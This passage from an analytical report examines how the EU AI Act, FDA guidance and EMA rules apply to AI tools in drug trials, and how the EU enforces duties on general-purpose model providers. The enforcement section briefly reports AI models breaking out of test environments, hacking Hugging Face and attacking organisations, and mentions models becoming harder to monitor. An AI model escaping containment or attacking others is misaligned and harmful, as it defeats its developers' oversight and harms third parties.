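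It is less clear whether the Act applies when an AI tool cleans trial data and only a table of results reaches Europe, in the sponsor's filing with the European Medicines Agency (EMA). If filing the table counted as using the tool's output in the EU, the Act would cover AI tools in almost every global trial. The practical effect would be small, though, because few data-cleaning tools are high-risk.

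### The research exemption

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and ...". Article 2(8) also exempts work on an AI system before it is placed on the market or put into service. This second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the drug industry federation EFPIA argues that these articles exempt systems "used solely for the purpose of medicines R&D". In its own statement, EFPIA adds that well-established laws and guidance already govern how companies develop medicines. The text gives EFPIA's reading some support, since Article 2(6) does not limit the exemption to academic research or exclude research on people.

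But EFPIA's phrase "used solely" describes how a customer uses a system, while the exemption depends on why someone developed it. Suppose a hospital software company sells a tool for deciding which heart patients need urgent care, and a sponsor uses it only to find trial participants. The sponsor's use is research, but the company developed the tool for treatment. Under the recital on this exemption, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act still applies to any AI system not developed solely for research, even when researchers use it.

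The federation's reading is therefore convincing for a program that a drug company builds to search for molecules, but weaker for products that vendors also sell for routine care. A tool built on a general-purpose model falls between the two. Nobody developed the model solely for research, so it can't be exempt, but the vendor could argue that its tool is a separate system made only for trials.

Some lawyers expect regulators to take a stricter view. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) concludes that tools which sort study participants using biometric signals would get no research carve-out. It relies on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). But those guidelines cover only whether a system is high-risk, a question that does not arise for systems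 that Article 2(6) exempts from the Act. They are also not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the dispute. Companies had asked the Commission to explain how the exemption applies to pre-clinical research and the development of medical products, according to Interoperable Europe, an EU website.

Mondaq's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge for AI* reports that the exemption for work before a product's launch does not cover testing AI medical devices in real-world conditions.

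### High-risk tools and the delay

A tool can be high-risk in two ways. The first, under Article 6(1), applies to AI that is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if an outside body has to assess the product before sale. Most AI medical devices meet this test, including software that reads scans for diagnosis, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. A program that only measures tumours for a trial is a harder case, because it may not be a medical device.

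Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage and sorting people by sensitive traits, such as health, that a system infers from biometric data. The Commission's draft gives the example of a system that films how patients walk and assigns them to early or advanced stages of a disease. Osborne Clarke points out that heart recordings also count as biometric data. A tool stays in the high-risk class even if a doctor reviews its output, because human oversight is one of the duties that come with that class.

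A patient-selection tool that reads only doctors' notes would therefore probably not be high-risk, but under the draft, adding a module that grades heart disease from electrocardiograms (ECGs) could make the whole system high-risk. The European Commission's examples of high-risk AI also include a system that assesses whether somebody can receive a certain medical treatment. That description seems to fit trial selection, but the legal text behind it concerns public benefits and services, and a place in a company's trial is not clearly a public benefit or service.

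If a vendor markets a general-purpose system as suitable for any task, the draft treats foreseeable high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's advertising promotes them.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documents and logs, and show that the system meets the requirements before supplying it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus, postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Commission had wanted to tie the start to the availability of technical standards, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The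 European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, still gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

The delay also means that more older products can avoid the duties, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities are an exception. Medical devices may get further relief. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes a separate proposal to move them to a part of the Act that leaves most requirements to the device laws.

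### Article 25 and the firms behind the tool

High-risk systems usually contain parts from several firms. Under Article 25, a deployer or another third party becomes the provider, with all the provider's duties, if it

- puts its own name on a high-risk system,
- makes a substantial modification to one, or
- changes the purpose of an ordinary system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

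The original provider is then no longer responsible for that system but must help the new provider. Since the July 2026 amendment, which is included in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this help has covered technical documents, known weaknesses and access for testing. An original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A large supplier of general-purpose AI systems has an obvious reason to add such a clause.

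Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any firm that supplies an AI model, tool or service for it to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. Free and open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose models.

Most contracts pass duties down the supply chain, as when a sponsor passes GDPR duties to its contractors. Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act works in the opposite direction. It gives a small vendor a legal basis for asking a large model provider for information, but no extra bargaining power. The two firms must specify the "necessary" help in a written agreement, and the model provider's lawyers will probably write the first draft. The EU's AI Office may publish template contract terms, but nobody has to use them.

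### How the FDA would judge a model

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft framework for deciding whether a model is credible for one stated use. The FDA does not approve the model in general. A model that is good enough to flag missing data may be unacceptable for deciding who needs hospital care. The framework has seven steps:

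1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will count.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to show that the output is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate.

Risk in the third step combines model influence, which is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how much harm a wrong decision could do. The FDA's example is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. A sponsor wants a model to predict which trial participants are at low risk and can go home after a dose, while the others stay in hospital for 24 hours. The sponsor needs very strong evidence that the model works, because the model alone determines who goes home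 and a participant wrongly sent home could die.

If the evidence falls short, the sponsor can give the model less influence, for instance by basing the decision partly on a blood test. The sponsor can also test the model more rigorously, add safeguards, change the model, or decide not to use it for that purpose.

A tool that suggests trial participants would usually carry less risk if a doctor confirms each suggestion. But while the doctor can reject unsuitable patients on the list, they may never see the suitable patients whom the tool left off it. A good plan would therefore have the doctor also review a sample of the records that the tool rejected.

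The framework applies to evidence from laboratory and animal studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and monitoring after approval. It excludes drug discovery and purely operational uses, as Hogan Lovells' *FDA unveils long-awaited guidance on AI use* notes. Excluding discovery is reasonable because a molecule suggested by an AI model must pass the same tests as any other. Operational uses are harder to separate, because a task that looks clerical, such as drafting a side-effect report, can affect the safety evidence if the model omits a symptom.

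### What is in force

In January 2026, the FDA and EMA published ten joint principles for AI that firms use to generate or analyse evidence, from laboratory studies through to manufacturing (EMA, *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development*, 2026). Their recommendations include a clear context of use, effort in proportion to risk, good documentation of data, and monitoring throughout a system's life. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* describes them as principles that industry "can consider", so ArentFox Schiff's *Model Behavior* puts it strongly when it tells clients that they apply to CROs and to software and data vendors as well as sponsors.

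Annex 22, a proposed addition to the EU's guide to Good Manufacturing Practice (the rules for making medicines), would have more force. The 2025 draft would keep generative AI and large language models out of critical tasks, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, because these models can give different answers to the same input. For example, firms could use an image classifier that stays fixed after training to reject cracked vials, but they could not use a chatbot to decide whether to release a batch. They could still use language models for less critical work under human supervision.

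Many respondents to the consultation wanted to use generative AI more widely, and EMA began to reassess the restriction, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. EMA scheduled a workshop on the subject for 30 June and 1 July 2026. The text was still a draft in August, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), which sells AI software to drug firms.

| Rule | Legal force | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
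| AI Act, Annex III uses | Binding | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, medical devices and other regulated products | Binding | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| Commission guidelines on high-risk systems | Not binding | Draft; consultation until 23 July 2026 |
| FDA credibility framework | Not binding | Draft; FDA still working on the final version in June 2026 |
| EMA and FDA principles | Voluntary | Published in January 2026 |
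| EU guidance on AI in clinical development | Not binding | Early drafting in June 2026; completion planned for 2027 |
| Annex 22 | Guidance on binding manufacturing law | Draft in August 2026 |

The FDA had received more than 1,400 comments on its framework, according to a report from a June conference (Eglovitch, 2026, *DIA*). By July the agency had also lost several leaders who had promoted AI, including its commissioner, Marty Makary. It was unclear who now led its AI work, although the acting commissioner called AI a top priority (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). In July the FDA's drug centre added plans for a further document on checking AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical studies (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). Later versions may have unfamiliar titles because US agencies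 are replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" under an executive order (FDA, 2026).

European guidance on AI in clinical trials had not reached the public concept paper stage by June, according to meeting notes from EMA (2026). Industry representatives at the meeting wanted regulators to agree early on terms, risk assessment and validation, partly through ICH, which produces the shared good clinical practice (GCP) guideline.

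### A patient-selection tool in the Boston trial

Suppose the Boston sponsor begins enrolling patients for its heart drug in January 2028. The CRO in Hyderabad rents a selection tool from a vendor in Singapore that has no office in the EU or the United States. The tool runs on a general-purpose model from a company in California. It reads Polish patients' notes and ECGs, grades their heart disease and sends each hospital a list of candidates. Doctors there decide whom to invite.

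The tool is probably high-risk under the Commission's draft because it grades disease from ECGs. The table is based on the assumptions that the tool is high-risk, that the vendor launched it after the duties began to apply, and that the research exemption does not cover it.

| Firm | Duty by law | Duty by contract | No duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor, Boston | Answers to regulators for the trial and its evidence | Its promises to the hospitals and the CRO | To follow the FDA's AI framework, unless a contract adds it |
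| CRO, Hyderabad | Deployer duties under the AI Act, because hospitals use the output in Poland | Validation, records and inspections for the sponsor; GDPR clauses | To apply the AI Act in trials with only Indian patients |
| Hospitals, Poland | Deployer duties under the AI Act; GDPR | The trial agreement | To assess the tool's conformity, unless they rebrand or substantially change it |
| Vendor, Singapore | Provider duties under the AI Act, including the assessment before supply | Audits and notice of changes for the CRO | To submit anything to the FDA |
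| Model provider, California | A written agreement with the vendor; the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models | The help that this agreement specifies | To check that the tool picks the right patients |

A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor its performance and keep its logs. The sponsor would have the same duties if it ran the tool itself.

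Much of the table depends on facts the vendor controls. If the vendor removed the ECG module, the tool would probably stop being high-risk. If a court accepted the research exemption, the Act would not cover the tool. In either case, the vendor, the CRO and the hospitals would have no high-risk duties. The sponsor's position would hardly change, because under GCP someone should still validate the software, and the FDA and EMA can still question the evidence.

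The model provider is the least involved in the trial in every version. If the sponsor wants to know which kinds of ECG the model misreads, it has to ask the CRO, which asks the vendor. The vendor can ask the model provider only for what their agreement covers.

### When the model changes mid-trial

In June 2028, with half the patients enrolled, the model provider retires the version that the tool uses. Before switching to the new version, the vendor runs both on 1,000 saved records, in which doctors have identified 200 suitable patients. The old version finds 180 of them and the new one finds 190.

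The new version finds more suitable patients overall, but the total doesn't show how many individual results changed. Suppose it finds 16 patients whom the old version missed and misses 6 whom the old version found. The two versions then give different results for 22 of the 200 suitable patients. If most of the 16 are over 80, the second half of the trial will have older participants than the first.

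Switching patient-selection tools during a trial does not ruin the comparison between the drug and a placebo, because the trial assigns patients at random after the tool has selected them. But it does affect which patients the average result describes. A statistician who knows the date of the switch can compare patients selected before and after it. If nobody recorded the date, a shift in the results could be mistaken for the drug wearing off or for the effect of a badly run hospital.

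Under the AI Act, the vendor has to decide whether it has made a substantial modification, which is a change that it did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the vendor described in advance how it would test and approve new model versions, it could probably switch versions without a new assessment. If it planned nothing and the new version performs differently, it may need a new assessment before hospitals continue to use the tool.

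If the CRO itself replaces the model and the change is substantial, the CRO becomes the provider. Article 25 is less clear about a model provider that changes the model behind a live service, because that provider could count as a third party that has modified the tool. According to CERRE, the Commission is preparing guidelines on Article 25 and substantial modification.

The update could also bring an older tool under the Act's high-risk duties. If the vendor had launched this tool in 2026, those duties would apply only once the vendor significantly changed the design. A vendor in that position has a reason to keep an old model even when a newer one is safer.

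In its draft, the FDA expects sponsors to keep checking that a model suits its context of use, and to repeat the relevant tests after a change. A sponsor can repeat them only if it knows about the change. Its contract with the CRO should therefore require notice before any new version, temporary access to the old one, and a record of which version was used to assess each patient. The CRO needs the same terms from the vendor, and the vendor needs them from the model provider.

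The model provider is unlikely to keep an old version running for one trial. The vendor could instead run its own copy of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, so that nobody else could retire or change it. The vendor would have to give up some performance and find another way to get the written help that Article 25(4) requires, because the model's developer may not know who has downloaded it.

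### Evidence of change among suppliers

Regulators' figures show that drug companies are using AI more, but not whether suppliers are checking it better. The FDA's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023, and officials reported a continuing rise in June 2026, according to RAPS's *DIA*. In a manufacturing survey described by European Pharmaceutical Review, 65% of respondents planned to use AI for predictive maintenance within twelve months, and 61% planned to use AI-based language interfaces. These plans show little about how the tools will be validated.

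There is better evidence that the drafts have influenced documents. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, an industry association, has published a guide to AI in regulated work, written by more than 20 experts from companies and universities. Martin Heitmann, a consultant who volunteers for the association, told the June conference that the guide's concepts are based on EMA and FDA guidelines. A CRO in Hyderabad could adopt the guide without any legal duty, which would be a de facto effect of rules that the regulators have not finished. But the guide is a set of recommendations, and only an audit could show whether a CRO follows them.

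Suppliers' statements need particular care at this stage because suppliers may have written confident policies before regulators had decided what to require. A vendor that advertises compliance with Annex 22 can mean only the draft, and EMA may still change the part on generative AI. Under the FDA's credibility framework, a vendor cannot get general approval for a model, because the sponsor has to justify each use. *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that experts at a legal conference in December 2025 were still asking the FDA to explain how it would regulate AI that helps to develop or make a drug but is not part of the product.

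Sponsors' contracts and audits could provide stronger evidence. A researcher with access to them could check whether clauses on model versions became more common after the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, and whether auditors found that vendors gave notice of version changes. The researcher could also compare a CRO's trials for American and European sponsors with its purely Indian ones. Even if the CRO tested AI tools equally well in both, foreign rules might not be the reason, because any client loses money when a tool picks the wrong patients.

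### Suppliers with no office in Europe or the United States

The AI Act applies to the vendor in Singapore, and breaching the high-risk duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Collecting that fine in Singapore would be difficult. Authorities have more influence over the hospitals because they can restrict the tool's use in Poland. A foreign provider of a high-risk system must also appoint a representative in the EU before supplying it there, which gives officials someone to contact. In practice, the Act will therefore probably affect vendors whose European customers ask for the paperwork. It is much less likely to affect a subcontractor that supplies one component and has no European customers of its own.

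Regulators can affect the vendor sooner by rejecting data. The FDA doesn't need a final AI framework to reject results that a sponsor can't explain. The sponsor can then drop the vendor, but only if it knows about the tool. A CRO could use a language model to clean data without telling anyone, and the sponsor and the FDA might not notice unless an inspector asked how staff had corrected the data.

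Annex 22 could apply to a narrower group but bind it most strictly. A factory in India that makes medicines for the EU must follow EU-standard manufacturing practice, and inspectors can visit it. Under the annex, the factory would also have to control its AI supplier by contract. The draft could also spread beyond Europe, because EMA's inspectors wrote it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of inspectorates on several continents that includes the FDA. The network's committee supported creating an expert group on AI in November 2026, according to a notice published with Pütz's *AI in the GMP Environment*. If members adopt the same text, inspectors from a factory's own country could ask it similar questions about AI.

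The joint principles carry no penalty, so they affect a supplier only when a customer writes them into a contract or the supplier chooses to follow them. They may matter more as a starting point for an ICH guideline, which would give regulators outside the EU and the United States a common text to adopt and could cover trials that produce no evidence for either market.

A vendor can meet all its customers' demands without giving them all the same service. As with audit trails, a client that sells only in India would probably get the log of model versions, but not the doctors' review of rejected patients unless it asked and paid for it.

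## The EU AI Act and providers of general-purpose models

In the heart-drug trial, the California company that supplies the AI model has few duties that concern the trial itself. But the AI Act also regulates companies for offering general-purpose models in the EU, whatever their customers use them for. A few companies supply most of the models on which vendors and contract research organisations (CROs) build their tools, so a rule that changes how those companies work could affect research supply chains everywhere.

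### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market. The provider must

- keep technical documentation for the authorities,
- give documentation to firms that build AI systems on the model,
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence need only meet the copyright and summary duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

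Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm, and the Act presumes it for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main dangers, including help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI.

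These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older ones into line.

### The Code of Practice

The Act's wording is general, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a provider writes a framework that defines which risks it will not accept, tests its models against it, and sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

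When the Commission published the first list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and about 20 others had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese provider was on the list.

Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but the Act binds Meta and xAI too. A provider that doesn't sign has to show the AI Office in some other way that it complies.

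### What firms that build on a model receive

The vendor in Singapore, which built its patient-selection tool on the Californian model, is what the Act calls a downstream provider. The model's provider should give it enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet its own duties under the Act. An annex lists the minimum, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, how to connect it to other software, and the kinds of data used to train it. Signatories to the transparency chapter also promise to answer further requests, normally within 14 days, and to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years.

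The vendor does not have to negotiate for this information, which helps a small firm dealing with a very large one. But the documentation describes the model in general, so the vendor still depends on its contract for anything specific to the trial, such as which heart recordings the model misreads.

The CRO in Hyderabad may get less information. If its staff just paste doctors' notes into the provider's own chat service to draft side-effect reports, the CRO has not built an AI system and is not a downstream provider. It can rely only on its contract and whatever the provider publishes.

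Since August 2026, downstream providers have also been able to report a model provider to the AI Office through a dedicated channel, and the Commission promises to keep these reports confidential. This gives vendors that cannot afford to sue their supplier a way to complain, provided they know what the supplier left out.

A vendor can also become a model provider by retraining someone else's model heavily enough. Commission guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original, far more than a vendor would need to adapt a large model to clinical records.

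### The first months of enforcement

For the first year, the AI Office could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, require providers to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

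| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | Enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August | AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesperson says it could restrict, withdraw or recall models |
| October | Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic about hacks by their AI agents |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January |

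In August, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to be ready.

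The later questions followed two incidents that summer. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

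In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, however, the Commission said it had only sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

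Written answers are also weak evidence of what happens in a laboratory. An open letter summarised by Uuk asks the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, such as those about computing use and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves.

### Companies that cite the Act

The widest survey of companies' responses comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which collected data on 2,973 companies worldwide. According to Euronews, 13% had a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53% cited the AI Act, and 47% of the companies citing it were headquartered outside the EU.

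About 386 companies had a framework, some 205 of them cited the Act, and roughly 96 of those, or about 3% of the sample, had their headquarters outside the EU. The foundation calls the effect "not yet broad-based" and finds it concentrated where companies have the most to gain in the European market. American firms made up 35% of the non-EU group, more than firms from any other country, and just over half of them were in information technology.

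Non-EU companies that cited the Act were more likely than EU companies to have an AI plan and board oversight, but neither shows that a company follows its plan. Across the whole sample, only 12.4% of companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how the review would operate.

The Act can apply to companies with headquarters outside the EU, although Euronews describes the non-EU companies as having no legal obligation to follow it. OpenAI, for example, is based in San Francisco but must comply for the models it offers in Europe. A bank in Singapore with no European business might cite the Act because its managers find it useful. Both would count towards the 47%, but only the bank would be an example of the de facto Brussels Effect. To separate the two groups, a researcher would need to know where each company sells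 and uses its AI products.

The opinion article in The Brussels Times argues that running separate AI governance systems for different markets may be so complex that global firms will follow the Act everywhere. This is plausible for committees and written policies, which cost little to extend to another office, but less so for a safeguard that costs money every time someone uses the product.

### Training-data summaries before and after enforcement

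The summaries required by Article 53 give better evidence of compliance, because anyone can check whether a provider has published one. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by 12 January 2026, five months after the duty began. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published no adequate summary. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* had already criticised three signatories of the Code for the same failure.

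Preparing a summary was evidently manageable. The official template is six pages long, and the small Swiss team behind the open model Apertus earned top marks. Of the five summaries, only Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed. The more likely reason for the delay is that the AI Office could not yet fine anyone. A large company therefore had little to lose by waiting, and could avoid giving information to competitors and copyright holders.

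The number of summaries rose as enforcement approached and kept rising afterwards.

| Date in 2026 | Summaries found | Models apparently missing one | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | 5 | Not counted | Blankvoort and colleagues |
| July | 11 models covered | Not counted | Maynard |
| 7 August | 39 | 20 | AI Accountability Lab |
| Early December | 80 | 46 | AI Accountability Lab |

Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI had each published at least one training-data summary by July. Maynard found none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) shows that those three companies had published summaries by 7 August, five days after enforcement began. The timing suggests that the threat of fines mattered, although the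 summaries are so hard to find that Maynard may have missed some.

Chinese providers published later. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found a summary only from MiniMax. By December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* also listed summaries from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. This is good evidence that the Act's extraterritorial scope affects what companies in China publish. Because the Act requires a summary from anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, these summaries aren't evidence of voluntary adoption.

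The share of models with a summary was 66% (39 of 59) in August and 63% (80 of 126) in December. The small drop probably means little, because the December total also includes new releases and older models that the lab had not counted before.

The summaries were mostly mediocre. In December the lab graded OpenAI's C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Anthropic and Meta got similar grades, and Google did slightly better on usefulness. Small open developers got the best grades. These are the lab's own judgments, but some of the gaps behind them are easy to verify. The template asks which websites a provider's software collected data from, and in August the lab found no provider that had named them. Most mentioned Common Crawl, a regularly updated archive of web pages, without giving the version, so a publisher couldn't tell whether its articles were included.

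Signing the Code seems to have made little difference here. Meta, which had refused to sign it, received similar grades to Anthropic, which had signed all of it.

Even a complete summary would leave a lot out. The template has three size bands for text, the largest covering everything above 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Maynard found Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a small open model from Hugging Face in the same band. Nobody audits the answers. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that a list of contents also does not reveal the practices and reasoning that shaped a dataset.

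Some answers are still informative. OpenAI and Meta both disclosed that they train on user data. A contract research organization (CRO) that handles patients' notes would want to know this, but it would have to check its contract to find out whether the provider can use the CRO's data.

### Delayed and withheld models

Providers can also respond to regulation by holding a model back from Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. The figure for the UK was 7%. The study lists 68 cases, apparently counting a model twice if it was late or missing in both places. It attributes 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or a product that wasn't ready.

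Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI attributes this to tougher enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applied to language models. As on the web, companies seem to have reacted to how regulators applied the law as well as to its text.

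The cases are hard to attribute because GovAI had to rely on public sources, and it calls its attributions tentative. A company that wants looser rules has a reason to blame regulation for a delay its own engineers caused, so the count of 56 may be too high.

The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model available. The one exception in the EU was Claude 3 Opus, whose web app arrived 71 days late while the model was ranked first. Developers could use it through Anthropic's API from the start, so a European vendor building a tool for clinical trials would not have been delayed.

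GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, and no publicly released model reached the EU or UK late in the first five months of 2026. Companies were therefore not withdrawing from Europe as enforcement approached. But the data end two months before the AI Office gained its powers, so they don't cover how companies behaved once fines were possible.

In 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable, which had been widely available, and the version of Mythos it offered to selected organisations. GovAI concludes that American national security policy may now be a bigger barrier to access for Europeans than regulation. The interruption to Fable seems to have been temporary, since AI Accountability Lab's list includes an EU summary for a later version. Still, a CRO in Poland whose software depended on Fable could have lost access to the model mid-study.

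### Which rule changed the safety frameworks?

Leading developers now have written safety frameworks like those in the Code, but the idea did not come from the EU. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the Code, which built on what companies were already doing, appeared almost a year later.

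Later changes to the frameworks are harder to attribute to the EU AI Act because American states have passed similar laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both cover the largest developers.

| | EU Act and Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office; public summary only where needed to manage the risk | Developer must publish it | Developer must publish it |
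| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Differences between the Code and California's law help to identify which one a company was following. If a developer published its full framework for the first time in January 2026, California's law would be the better explanation, because the Code doesn't normally require publication. A framework that covers harmful manipulation would suggest the Code, which requires providers to assess that risk, because California's law doesn't include it in its definition of catastrophic risk.

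Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared and days before California's governor signed SB 53. The timing and content are consistent with European influence, but Google DeepMind had been researching manipulation for some time and might have added it anyway. OpenAI would be a more revealing case because it removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, before signing the Code. If it now tests for manipulation before every release, including those outside Europe, the Code is a likely cause.

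The same method works for training data. California's AB 2013 has required public summaries since January 2026, and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces that law and the EU duty partly to the same campaign by academics. A paragraph about training data on a company's website could therefore be a response to either law, but a completed EU template, with its size bands and yes-or-no questions, is clearly a response to the EU's. xAI has published EU summaries for two of its Grok models while asking an American appeals court to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against it. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

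### One set of safeguards or two

If the Act improves a provider's safety measures, people outside Europe benefit only if the provider applies them everywhere, and whether it does depends on the measure.

| Measure | Could a provider limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Protecting the model's files from theft | Hardly, since a thief could take the same model from a less secure data centre elsewhere |
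| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | No, if it sells the same model everywhere |
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Only by training a second model |
| Blocking dangerous requests | Yes, by the customer's location |
| Monitoring how customers use the model | Yes, by the customer's location |

The measures at the top of the table are the most likely to spread, because a provider that limited them to the EU would have to develop or protect two separate models. Filters and monitoring are what Siegmann and Anderljung call late forks, so a provider could cheaply switch them off for some customers. It may still keep them on everywhere, because a chatbot that helps someone make a weapon would damage the company's reputation as badly in Chicago as in Madrid.

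The effect of testing also depends on how the provider responds to the results. If a test shows that a model gives useful advice on making a toxin, that finding is true of the model in every country, but the provider could respond by adding a filter only for European customers. GovAI's finding that releases in 2026 were simultaneous suggests that Europeans and Americans get the same models, but it doesn't show that they get the same filters.

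Researchers could test whether a provider filters requests differently in the EU and the United States by adapting the method of the website studies. They would send the same several hundred risky requests from accounts in Madrid and Chicago, through both the app and the programming interface, and repeat each request because a model can respond differently each time. If the provider blocked 90% of them in Madrid and 60% in Chicago, it would be applying different filters in the two markets. Equal rates would show uniform practice but not its cause, since the company might have chosen the same filters without the Act.

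### Models that stay inside the company

The hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models raised the question of whether the Act covers models that a company has not yet released or never will. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing until the provider places the model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a business. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" in the Hugging Face incident.

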